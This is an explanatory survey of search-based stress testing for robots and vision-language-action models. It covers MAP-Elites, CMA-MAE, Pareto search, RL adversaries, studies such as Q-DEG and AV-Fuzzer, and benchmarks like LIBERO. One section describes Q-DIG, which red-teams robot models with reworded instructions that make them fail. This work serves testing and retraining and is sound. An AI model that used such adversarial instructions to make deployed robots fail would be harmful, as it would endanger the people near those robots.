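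The same process makes the search narrow. Once the cloud covers one failure, near-copies of that failure rank at the top. A scenario that might lead to a different failure usually begins as a harmless pass, so it ranks at the bottom and doesn't affect where the cloud moves next. As a result, the cloud shrinks around the first failure. Restarting from another place can help, but the search will often find the same failure again if it is easy to reach from most starting points.

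If the corridor search ranks collisions by impact speed, it will settle on scenarios in which the robot hits somebody at its full 1 m/s, before the brakes come on. It will discard scenario E, in which the robot hits a slow pedestrian at a little over 0.4 m/s, although the developers may want to know about that one too. Genetic algorithms have the same problem. Humeniuk and colleagues write that using a single objective left many similar tests in the last generation. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CMA-ES also clustered around a few configurations in a search for scenes in which robot arms fail.

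### Quality diversity search

Quality diversity search sorts runs into kinds and keeps the worst run of each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the simplest version, MAP-Elites. Besides a fitness function, the tester chooses a few measures, which are numbers that describe what sort of run it was. Dividing the range of each measure into bands gives a grid of cells, called the archive. The algorithm is short:

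1. Run some random scenarios and put each into the cell that matches its measures. If several fall into one cell, keep only the most dangerous.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate a copy of its scenario.
3. Run the copy and compute its fitness and measures. Store it if its cell is empty or if it is more dangerous than the scenario already there.
4. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

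For the corridor, one measure could be the pedestrian's speed and the other the robot's speed at the closest approach. Sorting all the corridor runs so far, including those from the first two rounds, gives this archive:

| | Robot below 0.5 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pedestrian (below 0.8 m/s) | collision (steps out at 8.4 s) | empty |
| Walking pedestrian (0.8 to 1.6 m/s) | 0.4 m miss (8.0 s) | collision (8.6 s) |
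| Running pedestrian (above 1.6 m/s) | empty | 0.3 m miss (8.6 s) |

A search for the single worst run would be unlikely to keep the runner's near miss, because it has already found two collisions. MAP-Elites keeps the near miss and will eventually mutate it. If a mutation delays the runner's start from 8.6 to 9.0 seconds, the robot hits the runner at full speed. Running pedestrians avoided the robot in the earlier rounds, but those rounds had not tried this start time.

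No scenario can fill the empty bottom left cell, because a runner needs less than 1.25 seconds to cross, and by then the robot has braked for less than 0.45 seconds and is still moving at over 0.55 m/s. The top right cell is empty only because the search hasn't yet found a scenario that fits it. A slow pedestrian who steps out at 8.5 seconds would fill it with another collision. Mouret and Clune point out that an archive may have gaps for either reason. The tester can't tell which from the archive alone, so an empty cell isn't evidence that the robot is safe in those situations.

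The choice of measures determines which failures count as different. Zhao and colleagues used the vision-language-action model's activations just before it outputs its first movement, so two scenes land in different cells if the model processes them differently. The activations consist of one to four thousand numbers, which the researchers compressed to two. Those two retain about half of the variation, so scenes that differ only in the other half share a cell, and the archive keeps only the worst scene in each cell.

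### The CMA-MAE threshold

*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) notes that MAP-Elites needs many fitness evaluations. This is because its mutations are random. An earlier algorithm, CMA-ME, improves on this by letting CMA-ES propose the scenarios and rewarding it for improving the archive. It scores each scenario by how much it beats the one already in its cell. The drawback is that the score collapses as soon as the search finds something good. If five scenarios in a row land in one cell with a fitness of 100, their scores are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the search immediately leaves a promising area.

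Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, fix this with a threshold that rises gradually. In their algorithm, CMA-MAE, each cell has a threshold *t*. A scenario with fitness *f* gets the score *f* − *t*, and if *f* is above *t*, the threshold moves part of the way towards it:

*t* ← (1 − α)*t* + α*f*

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues used α = 0.1, with the failure rate over four runs as the fitness and all thresholds starting at 0. Suppose two successive scenes land in the same cell and the robot fails in three of four runs in each:

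- The first scene scores 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and the threshold rises to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075.
- The second scores 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675, and the threshold rises to 0.9 × 0.075 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.1425.

If the search keeps producing such scenes, the fifth scores only 0.49. A scene in an unvisited cell that makes the robot fail half the time scores 0.5, so it ranks higher. This lets the search explore the first cell before the scoring steers it elsewhere.

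With α = 0, the threshold never moves, and all these scenes score 0.75, as in plain CMA-ES. With α = 1, the second scene already scores 0, as in CMA-ME. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove both equivalences under mild conditions. A tester can therefore use α to set how long the search stays with one kind of failure.

The rule can replace a scene with one in which the robot fails less often. After the two scenes above, the threshold is 0.1425, so a scene with a failure rate of 0.25 passes it and replaces a scene with a rate of 0.75. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) therefore advises implementers to store the best scenario of each cell separately.

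### Trading size against effect

A large disturbance usually does more damage than a small one, so a search that rewards only damage tends towards extreme disturbances. Covering the camera completely will make most robots fail, but developers learn little from it. Multi-objective search scores the size of the disturbance and its effect separately. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search returns the Pareto front, the set of scenarios that no other scenario dominates.

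Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, used this to test a Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers around a taped track. A scenario is a set of up to ten circular patches of noise on the camera image. The search tries to change the steering command as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible. Suppose its archive holds two sets of patches:

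| Patches | Pixels altered | Change in steering |
|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 0.1 |
| Q | 900 | 0.4 |

Neither P nor Q dominates the other. If the search then finds R, which alters 700 pixels and changes the steering by 0.4, R dominates Q and replaces it. If it finds S, with 500 pixels and a change of 0.05, P dominates S and the search discards it. The front is now P and R, and the tester can choose between a subtle disturbance and a strong one. The Dawn engineers instead combined their warning signs into a weighted sum, so they had to decide how much each sign mattered before they saw any results.

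In each of 1,000 iterations, the algorithm picks a random member of the archive and adds, removes, moves or resizes a patch. It applies the changed set of patches to 51 representative camera images, so that the patches don't work on just one view. It then updates the archive by the dominance rule. If the archive grows beyond 20 members, the algorithm drops one from the most crowded part of the front.

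Sohail and colleagues also guided the mutations using the network's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes in each pixel. They used the gradients to estimate which parts of the image influence the steering most, and placed patches there more often. A tester who has the control software only as a compiled program can't do this.

The robot doesn't drive during this search. Sohail and colleagues point out that a large change in the steering command doesn't always make the robot fail, and that a series of small changes can add up to a failure. So they ran the final patches in a simulator to see which made the rover leave the track. That check removes false alarms, but it can't recover patches that the search discarded because their effect on single images looked too small.

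A search can also use difference from earlier tests as an objective. Humeniuk and colleagues did this in AmbieGen by rewarding a room for differing from its parent. They used NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for optimizing several objectives at once. This produced more varied tests, although a room that differs from its parent may still resemble other rooms in the population.

### Adversaries that react to the robot

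In all the searches described so far, the algorithm fixes the scenario before the run begins. The search is harder if the pedestrian can change pace during the run. If the pedestrian chooses among five speeds every tenth of a second for two seconds, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible crossings. The number grows exponentially with the length of the run, which Corso and colleagues call the biggest drawback of optimising whole scenarios.

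Reinforcement learning avoids listing the crossings. It trains an adversary, which is a policy π that takes the current state *s*, such as the positions and speeds of robot and pedestrian, and returns the next disturbance *x* = π(*s*). The adversary learns from many runs to maximise the sum of its rewards,

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Suppose a collision in the twentieth step earns a reward of 10 and γ is 0.99. From the first step, that collision is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3, so training also reinforces the early moves that set it up. Adaptive stress testing, described above, uses this kind of learning and also rewards likely disturbances and small miss distances.

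The trained adversary can respond to what the robot does. In the corridor, it could slow the pedestrian when the robot starts to brake, so that the pedestrian is still in the way when the robot arrives. With a walking robot, it could wait to push until only one foot is on the ground. Corso and colleagues add that this approach copes well with randomness in the simulator, and that many of the algorithms need only a simulator that can reset and step forward. But training can take many runs and is sometimes brittle.

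An adversary that reads the robot's exact speed can time its moves better than any pedestrian, so the collisions it causes may be unrealistic. The adversary also gets no reward for variety, so once it finds one reliable way to make the robot fail, it will tend to repeat it.

### When the fitness function gives no direction

All these methods work by comparing scores, so they stop working when the scores are the same. If scenarios were scored only as pass or fail, A to D would all tie. The genetic algorithm would then select among them at random, and CMA-ES would have no basis for ranking them. Hansen advises treating a flat fitness as a reason to stop and rethink the fitness function, and the sample code in the tutorial prints a warning to that effect.

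Failure rates have a milder form of the problem. Zhao and colleagues ran each scene four times. If the robot fails in 10% of runs of a scene, all four runs pass with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the scene's measured failure rate is then zero, the same as for a scene in which the robot never fails. More scenes tie at zero as the robot becomes more reliable. A continuous measure, such as the gripper's final distance from the bowl, would separate some of them.

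CMA-MAE handles ties in fitness better than most algorithms. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that when every scenario has the same fitness, and α is strictly between 0 and 1, the algorithm moves towards the cells it has visited least. The search therefore spreads out instead of stalling, although nothing directs it towards the dangerous scenarios.

Impossible scenarios raise the same issue. AmbieGen gives every invalid room a score of zero, so a room with one misplaced wall scores the same as a room with many. Hansen suggests a penalty that grows with the distance from the nearest valid scenario, so that the search can move toward valid ones. Zhao and colleagues repair the scene instead. If the instruction mentions a bowl next to a plate and the search has put them far apart, a solver makes the smallest change that brings them together, and the size of that change counts against the scene.

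A fitness function has to suit the purpose of the search. Zhao and colleagues wanted successful runs in difficult scenes to retrain the robot, so they set a scene's score to zero if the robot failed all four runs. This also removes scenes in which the task is impossible. But a tester who used the same score to look for failures would steer the search away from the scenes in which the robot fails most reliably.

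### What each method needs and what it tends to miss

| Method | What it needs | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | a score for each scenario; values can be numbers or categories | those unlike the current best scenarios |
| CMA-ES | a score for each scenario; numerical parameters only | any second failure away from the one it has closed in on |
| MAP-Elites, CMA-MAE | a score and measures for each scenario | those that share a cell with a worse failure |
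| Pareto search | two or more scores for each scenario | those that another scenario beats on every objective |
| Reinforcement-learned adversary | a simulator that runs step by step, usually with access to its state | those that depend on things it can't control during a run, such as where the boxes stand |

In their basic form, these methods need neither gradients nor access to the robot's network. Sohail and colleagues used gradients to place their patches, and Zhao and colleagues used activations to define their cells, but both could have used something else, though their searches would have been less informed.

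The number of runs is harder to compare, because a "run" can be anything from a route calculation to a full simulation. AmbieGen needed only a path planner to evaluate its 20,000 rooms. The rover search processed 51,000 altered images without driving the rover. Zhao and colleagues simulated every run and were limited to 3,200. At four runs per scene, that allows 800 scenes, enough to fill at most 8% of an archive with 10,000 cells. When each run takes a lot of computation, Corso and colleagues suggest Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next scenario with a statistical model like the one in Part-X. Such models work poorly when scenarios have many parameters.

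A tester who needs only one counterexample can reasonably start with CMA-ES if the parameters are numerical, or with a genetic algorithm if they include choices such as which sensor fails. Finding out how many different things are wrong with the robot requires an archive, and the tester has to decide in advance which differences matter. If the robot's weakness is in how it reacts to other agents, fixed scenarios may never trigger it, and training an adversary may be worth the extra runs.

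## Simulation experiments comparing search with random testing

Researchers judge whether a search is worthwhile by comparing it with random testing. They give both methods the same robot, range of scenarios, oracle and budget, then count the failures each one finds. The budgets must be equal because a search with ten times as many runs would usually find more failures even with a poor algorithm.

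### Early studies on mobile robots and cars

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2021), in *Fuzzing Mobile Robot Environments for Fast Automated Crash Detection*, compared search with random testing on a set of scenarios small enough to test completely. Their robot, a Husky, is a wheeled research robot about a metre long. It had to drive out of one U-shaped obstacle and into another ten metres away. The second obstacle could stand in 8 places and face 8 ways, and the width and depth of both obstacles could each take 3 values, giving 8 × 8 × 3⁴ = 5,184 scenarios. They simulated every scenario five times and stored the results. Each testing method then picked scenarios and received the stored results, so no method could do better just because a run went differently.

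The search method PHYS-FUZZ uses earlier runs to predict how dangerous each untested scenario is, and picks those it predicts are most dangerous. It measures danger by time to impact, the number of seconds the robot was from hitting something. A simpler version, BASE-FUZZ, uses only whether earlier runs passed or failed, and has no information about geometry, such as that 350° is close to 0°. In seven days of computing time, PHYS-FUZZ found 56.5% more failures than random selection and 7.0% more than BASE-FUZZ.

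BASE-FUZZ therefore already achieved most of the improvement over random selection. It has nothing to guide its search until a run ends in a crash, but that doesn't take long when crashes are as common as Woodlief and colleagues found here, at 5.17% of runs. If crashes were rarer, information about near misses would probably matter more.

Humeniuk and colleagues gave AmbieGen and a random search two hours each to generate rooms for a wheeled robot, then simulated the robot in them. Over 30 repetitions, AmbieGen found an average of 9 failures and random search found 2. The robot failed if it stalled before reaching its goal, which is not necessarily a safety failure.

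AmbieGen was also used to design roads that make a simulated car leave its lane. In two hours it found 14 failures, and random search found 8. (Frenetic, the best tool in a 2021 competition, also found 14.) AmbieGen produced about 138 valid roads in that time and random search produced 65. The car left its lane on about 10% of AmbieGen's roads and 12% of the random ones, so AmbieGen's roads were no harder, and it found more failures because it produced more of them. Random search produced fewer because, for each road it simulated, it generated 5,090 random roads, scored them with a simplified model of the car and kept only the best. AmbieGen returned about seven roads for the same number of evaluations.

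Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, tested Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their search decides when the other cars accelerate, brake or change lanes. Its fitness function is the smallest value during the run of

δ = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop),

where *d*(safe) is how far Apollo's car can travel without hitting anything and *d*(stop) is how far it needs to brake comfortably. A car with 40 metres of free road that needs 30 metres to stop has a δ of 10. If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, δ falls to −10. A genetic algorithm looks for scenarios with a low δ, and a second search explores the neighbourhood of each near miss. When the scores stop improving, the algorithm restarts from scenarios that differ as much as possible from the ones it has tried.

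Each method had ten hours on a simulated freeway and ten in a simulated city:

| Method | Violations on the freeway | Violations in the city | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Random fuzzing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A run took 3.6 minutes on average, so 20 hours allowed about 330 runs. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 13 to 1, but the ratio is very uncertain. If random fuzzing averaged four violations per 20 hours, it would still find one or none about 9% of the time. The lead over adaptive stress testing is less certain. That method also looks for likely failures, so counting failures doesn't measure how well it does what it was designed to do.

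Li and colleagues sorted the 13 violations into five types. In one, a car overtakes Apollo's car, cuts in and slows down, and Apollo's car hits it from behind. A test car of the company Pony.ai had a similar accident in California. The researchers then ran AV-Fuzzer for another 180 hours, and it found 46 more violations, all variants of the same five types. In the full 200 hours, adaptive stress testing found two of the types and random fuzzing found one. The number of types is more useful to a developer than the number of violations, although the number of types depends on how the researchers defined them.

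### How Q-DEG searches for difficult scenes

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who search for scenes in which robot arms fail using a method called Q-DEG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation). They tested three vision-language-action models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks with instructions such as "pick up bowl next to plate". All three models succeed more than 96% of the time in the default scenes.

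The search keeps the instruction fixed and changes 25 numbers that describe the scene. Ten are the coordinates of objects on the table, and six are the camera's position and orientation. The other nine set the position of the light, the colour of the table background and the colour of reflected highlights.

The experiments compared Q-DEG with randomization and plain CMA-ES. Randomization draws scenes from a fixed Gaussian distribution around the default scene. Plain CMA-ES searches for high failure rates without any reward for variety. All three methods searched the same 25 parameters with 3,200 runs each, enough for 800 scenes.

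If a search moves the bowl away from the plate, the instruction no longer fits the scene, so all three methods used the repair step described earlier. The solver looks for the scene that fits the instruction and has the smallest sum of squared changes. Suppose "next to" means within 20 centimetres and the search has put the bowl 30 centimetres from the plate. Moving only the bowl by 10 centimetres would cost 10² = 100, while moving both objects 5 centimetres towards each other costs 5² + 5² = 50, so the solver moves both. (Technically this is a mixed-integer quadratic program, because the costs are squares and some of the conditions can involve yes-or-no choices.)

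### Leaving out scenes in which every run fails

Zhao and colleagues count a scene as "feasibly adversarial" if the robot fails at least once in four runs and also succeeds at least once. As explained above, they wanted successful runs for retraining, so Q-DEG gives a scene no credit if all four runs fail:

| Failures in four runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

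With so few runs, which scenes count depends heavily on chance. A scene in which the robot fails half the time counts with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ − 0.5⁴, or about 88%. If the robot fails 90% of the time, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, or about 34%, the same as for a scene in which it fails 10% of the time. The count therefore leaves out most of the scenes in which the robot almost always fails.

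This rule determines how well random testing does in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues also tried wider random testing, drawing each parameter uniformly from its whole valid range. The models failed so consistently in these scenes that few of the scenes counted, with averages of 0 for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. A tester who simply wanted failures would have found plenty this way, and a search would have added little. Q-DEG's results apply to the narrower task of finding scenes at the edge of what a model can do.

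### Using the model's activations to measure variety

Q-DEG sorts scenes by the model's activations just before the robot's first movement. Sorting them by something visible instead, such as where the bowl stands, may not reflect how the model responds to them. The model may treat two bowl positions as practically the same but react very differently to a small change in the light.

To set up the archive, Zhao and colleagues found the two directions in which the model's activations varied most across 32 randomly altered scenes per task, and used them as the axes of a 100-by-100 grid. Keeping only two directions loses information. Q-DEG also records the activations before the arm moves, so two scenes with similar starting activations share a cell even if the robot will drop the bowl in one and reach for the wrong bowl in the other.

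A search that rewards variety by one measure will do well on that measure, so Zhao and colleagues also checked variety with a different one. They passed the first camera image of each scene through DINOv2, a general image-recognition network, and measured how far apart the outputs were. By this measure, Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for all three models.

Plain CMA-ES found about as many feasibly adversarial scenes as Q-DEG except on π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, where Q-DEG found the most. Zhao and colleagues think Q-DEG did better there because varied scenes serve as stepping stones to unusual ones that a direct search would not reach. Randomization produced scenes close to the default ones and caused few failures in OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

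### What the label "adversarial" means

For each method, Zhao and colleagues set aside 20% of the adversarial scenes it had found and used them as a test. The original models, before any retraining, had these success rates:

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 96.80% | 96.20% | 98.40% |
| Found by randomization | 29.15% | 56.25% | 77.38% |
| Found by CMA-ES | 27.90% | 45.75% | 54.98% |
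| Found by Q-DEG | 54.83% | 47.19% | 38.03% |

Q-DEG found by far the hardest scenes for π0.5, but its scenes for π0-FAST were much easier than those found by randomization. This is possible because a scene with one failure in four runs gets the same label as a scene with three. Small random changes were enough to make π0-FAST fail most of the time, so randomization collected mainly hard scenes. Q-DEG also collects easier scenes, because the CMA-MAE rule rewards a moderate failure rate if the scene lands in a cell with few earlier finds. This reward probably made its scenes easier on average, since plain CMA-ES, which lacks it, found scenes about as hard as the random ones.

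"Adversarial" describes how a method selected a scene, not how hard the scene is. The tester has to measure difficulty with new runs, because the four runs used to select the scene are too few. Each randomization scene for π0.5 must have had at most three successes in its original four runs, yet π0.5 succeeded in 77.38% of the new runs, so some of the original failures must have been due to chance.

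The test left out every scene in which π0-FAST had passed all four runs or failed all four, so the model's 29.15% is not its overall success rate under small random changes.

### Retraining on the scenes

Q-DEG keeps the shortest successful run from each adversarial scene as training data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on these runs, and added some of its original training data so that it would forget less. They did the same with the successful runs from the other two methods. For π0.5, the success rates were:

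| Test scenes | Before | After randomization data | After CMA-ES data | After Q-DEG data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 98.40% | 85.60% | 93.60% | 95.60% |
| Found by randomization | 77.38% | 77.98% | 83.33% | 88.09% |
| Found by CMA-ES | 54.98% | 49.39% | 69.17% | 58.00% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 38.03% | 61.82% | 70.45% | 81.81% |

The large rise from 38.03% to 81.81% was measured on scenes set aside from the same search that produced the training scenes, and some may be slightly altered copies of those training scenes. The scenes found by other methods are a more independent test. Among these, the Q-DEG data improved success on the random scenes but raised it by only 3 points on the CMA-ES scenes. Averaged over all four rows, success was less than 2 points higher with the Q-DEG data than with the CMA-ES data.

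For OpenVLA-OFT, the Q-DEG data led more clearly, averaging 79.21% against 70.10% for the next best method. For π0-FAST, the benefit was doubtful. Its success rate rose only from 54.83% to 56.13% in Q-DEG's own scenes and fell from 96.80% to 89.60% in the default scenes.

Retraining made π0.5 worse at the default tasks too. It failed 22 of 500 runs, up from 8 of 500 before retraining, so its score fell from 98.40% to 95.60%.

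Zhao and colleagues also tested the retrained models on a real Kinova robot arm. They built simulated copies of two tasks, grabbing the bowl at the centre of the table and the one next to the plate. Each search had 832 simulated runs to find scenes, and the arm then attempted each task 20 times with each model. For a fair comparison, they gave the original model the same amount of extra training on its old demonstrations. The original model often moved the gripper to an empty spot beside the target bowl, and the CMA-ES model often moved it to a different side of the bowl. The Q-DEG model reached the right bowl more consistently.

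This supports the retraining, although 20 attempts can only show large differences. If a model succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 27% to 73%. An attempt counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the right bowl, so the robot didn't have to lift it. Since the researchers tested the retrained models on two ordinary tasks, the result doesn't show that the scenes found in simulation would have made the real arm fail.

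### Changing the wording of the instruction

Q-DIG, by some of the same researchers, keeps the scene fixed and searches over instructions. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that succeeds when told to "push coke can" but misses the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

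The archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as slang, rare vocabulary, needless adverbs or step-by-step instructions. A vision-language model, given the scene, rewrites a stored instruction in a new style. The robot tries the new instruction several times, and a language model classifies the instruction by style. The fitness function is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the robot's success rate. Fitness peaks at 0.25 when the robot succeeds half the time and falls to 0.09 when it fails 90% of the time. This steers the search away from nonsense that no robot could follow.

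Srikanth and colleagues compared Q-DIG with two other methods, Embodied Red Teaming (ERT) and Rephrase. ERT ran for the same number of rounds as Q-DIG and used the instructions that caused the most failures as examples for the next round. Rephrase only asks a language model to reword the instruction, so it is the closest of the three to random testing. On ten LIBERO tasks, Q-DIG filled 97% of the cells, Rephrase 36% and ERT 33%. This result is weaker than it looks because only Q-DIG targeted those eight styles. Better evidence comes from a survey in which 40 people ranked Q-DIG's instructions as the most human-like, with an average rank of 1.67, against 2.10 for Rephrase and 2.24 for ERT.

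More varied failures did not reliably make better training data. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.4% of attempts with the original instructions and 63.9% with Q-DIG's. After training on Q-DIG's instructions, it succeeded in 88.9% of attempts with Q-DIG wordings it had not seen. Across all the test instructions, however, it succeeded more often when trained on ERT's wordings (87.3%) than on Q-DIG's (82.1%). Q-DIG's data was the best for only one of the three models on the LIBERO tasks, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6. On SimplerEnv, another set of simulated tasks, training on plain rephrasings helped most.

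The instructions had similar effects in simulation and on a real arm that had to push a can. With one of Q-DIG's wordings, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 simulated attempts and none of 10 real ones. Another wording worked every time, both in simulation and on the real arm. After training on other Q-DIG instructions, the real robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with the first wording.

### Stress tests without a search

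Some stress tests skip the search and just make conditions worse in a few steps. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, did this with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. A safety filter is software that changes a command from the robot's controller if the command might cause a collision, and SPARK is a benchmark for comparing such filters. The researchers ran the filters with 5, 15 and 30 obstacles and counted the time steps in which the robot was touching one. Four of the filters had these results:

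| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Safe set | 166 | 314 | 294 |

With 5 obstacles, three of these filters look equally safe. Of the three, the control barrier function is best with 15 obstacles, and the sliding-mode filter is best with 30. Two of the filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15.

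Ghosh and colleagues also delayed the distances that the filters received or added errors to them. The potential-field filter did badly in crowds and with small errors, but had the fewest collision steps when the distances arrived late. Testing only one kind of stress would have led to the wrong conclusion about this filter. The numbers are rough, because slow simulations limited the study to one benchmark case and a few random seeds. One long contact also counts as many collision steps. People set the stress levels by hand, so the study can't show how much worse the filters would do under a combination of obstacles, errors and delays that a search might find.

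### When random testing does nearly as well

A search can find few extra failures if the robot already fails often in random tests. If it fails in 85% of random scenarios, even a perfect search can find only about 1.18 times (1/0.85) as many failures in the same number of tests. If it fails in 0.3%, a perfect search could find over 300 times as many.

The method in *VLAMotor* (2026) selects scenes unlike the robot's training data. About 90% of these scenes made the models RT-1 and OpenVLA fail, but the improvement over a random generator was only 6.76%. In *SafePlanner* (2026), a test of planning software for self-driving cars, random inputs found 4 bugs, 40% of what the full method found. Systematic tests don't always find more failures than random ones. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares random tests with a regular grid that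 covers every part of the space once. In the one run of each, random testing found slightly more failures, possibly because it could also reach points between those of the grid.

*VLAMotor* and *SafePlanner* each use their own scenario space and random baseline, so their improvements are hard to compare. The UAV Testing Competition for drones, which started in 2024, standardises both. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), every entry places box-shaped obstacles in the same 70 by 40 metre area. The organisers score each set of tests by how close the drone comes to the obstacles and how much the tests differ.

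Which method finds more failures also depends on how often dangerous situations occur in real use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares tests spread evenly over different kinds of scenario with tests drawn at random from normal driving. Suppose there are ten kinds of scenario, failures occur in only one of them, and a tester runs 1,000 tests. Spreading the tests evenly puts 100 in the dangerous kind. If that kind makes up 1% of normal driving, random testing puts only about 10 there. If it makes up 40%, random testing puts about 400 there and will probably find more failures.

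### Why these results don't give a failure rate

All these comparisons measure how efficiently a method finds failures within a space that the researchers chose, and they give no information about failures outside it. Q-DEG can move the light and the bowl, for example, but it cannot test what the robot does when somebody reaches across the table.

These experiments also don't show how often a failure would happen in use. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for inputs that cause large errors in world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop. With 64 queries, its search reached a fixed error threshold in 54.7% of attempts, and random search did so in 10.9%. The paper points out that the 10.9% figure isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in deployment.

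Success rates from a search are especially easy to misread. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models on picking up an object. Its search learns from earlier runs which scenes are likely to fail, and favours scenes that are both risky and different from those already tested. The paper reports that the success rate of GR00T N1.6 "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". Only the selection of scenes changed, not the robot. A better search would lower the figure further, even though the robot would be just as safe.

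A developer who wants to act on the results still needs to know how common Q-DEG's scenes are. Retraining with Q-DEG's data lowered π0.5's performance by 2.8 percentage points in the default scenes and raised it by 43.8 points in Q-DEG's scenes. For a robot that met only these two kinds of scene, retraining would improve overall performance if Q-DEG's scenes made up more than about 6% of the total. The experiment can't show whether they exceed that share.

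## How search differs from benchmark evaluation

A benchmark is a set of tasks and conditions fixed before any robot is tested. Testers score every robot on the same cases, usually by success rate. In a search, each result affects which case comes next, so two robots soon face different tests.

Suppose a benchmark for the corridor consists of 500 fixed crossings. If delivery robot A gets through 490 of them and robot B through 480, A did slightly better on these crossings. A search might instead find that A hits slow pedestrians who step out late, while B hits runners. Neither method gives the other's result:

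| | Benchmark | Search |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | average success over fixed conditions | whether failures exist, and of what kind |
| Who chooses the cases | the designers, in advance | an algorithm, during the test |
| Do the cases depend on the robot? | no | yes |
| What the result is good for | comparing robots and tracking progress | debugging, retraining, refuting a safety claim |

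### LIBERO

Developers of vision-language-action models commonly report scores on LIBERO, which also supplied the pick-and-place tasks for Q-DEG. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. They took common phrases from written descriptions of everyday activities, turned them into instructions by filling in objects available in the simulator, and generated a scene, starting positions and a goal for each instruction. This procedure can produce any number of tasks, but the benchmark is a fixed set of 130.

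The Spatial, Object and Goal suites have ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot must use location to pick the right bowl from two identical ones. In Object, each task involves a different object, and in Goal, the scene stays the same while the goal changes. The other 100 tasks mix these demands, and ten longer tasks among them form the Long suite. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations in which a person steers the arm.

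The oracle is a logical formula such as On(bowl, plate), and a run succeeds as soon as the formula is true. The formula checks task completion but not safety, so a robot that knocks over a bottle on the way to the plate still succeeds.

The usual test covers the 40 tasks in Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with 50 runs of each. The best models now have success rates close to the maximum. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average of 72.4% for Diffusion Policy, an older method, and 97.6% for its own model. With 2,000 runs, the margin of error around 97.6% is about 0.7 points, so a difference of half a point between two leading models could easily be due to chance.

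### Harder versions designed by hand

A LIBERO test run has the same instruction, objects and background as the training demonstrations, with only slightly different starting positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that a model can therefore score well by memorising movements. They took three models that do well on LIBERO and tested them with changes to the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. Success rates often fell to zero when the positions or the task changed. With changed positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs, while OpenVLA and π0 never did.

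Some simple experiments support this explanation. A robot told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of soup that the researchers had put in its place. When nothing was there, it closed its gripper on air. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was "xxx". These trials show that the models relied heavily on the familiar scene, but not how much of the score came from memorisation.

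Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-Plus* by varying object layout, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. They generated 14,000 cases, ran several models on them and dropped the cases that all or most models solved. After some balancing, 10,030 cases remained. The selection made the test only slightly harder. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a changed camera position fell from 59.7% to 56.4%.

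Rewording the instructions hurt performance surprisingly little, so Fei and colleagues checked whether the models used the instruction at all. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the model's success rate dropped almost to zero, and it usually went for the original object. A tester who looked only at the score for reworded instructions would have concluded that the model understands language well.

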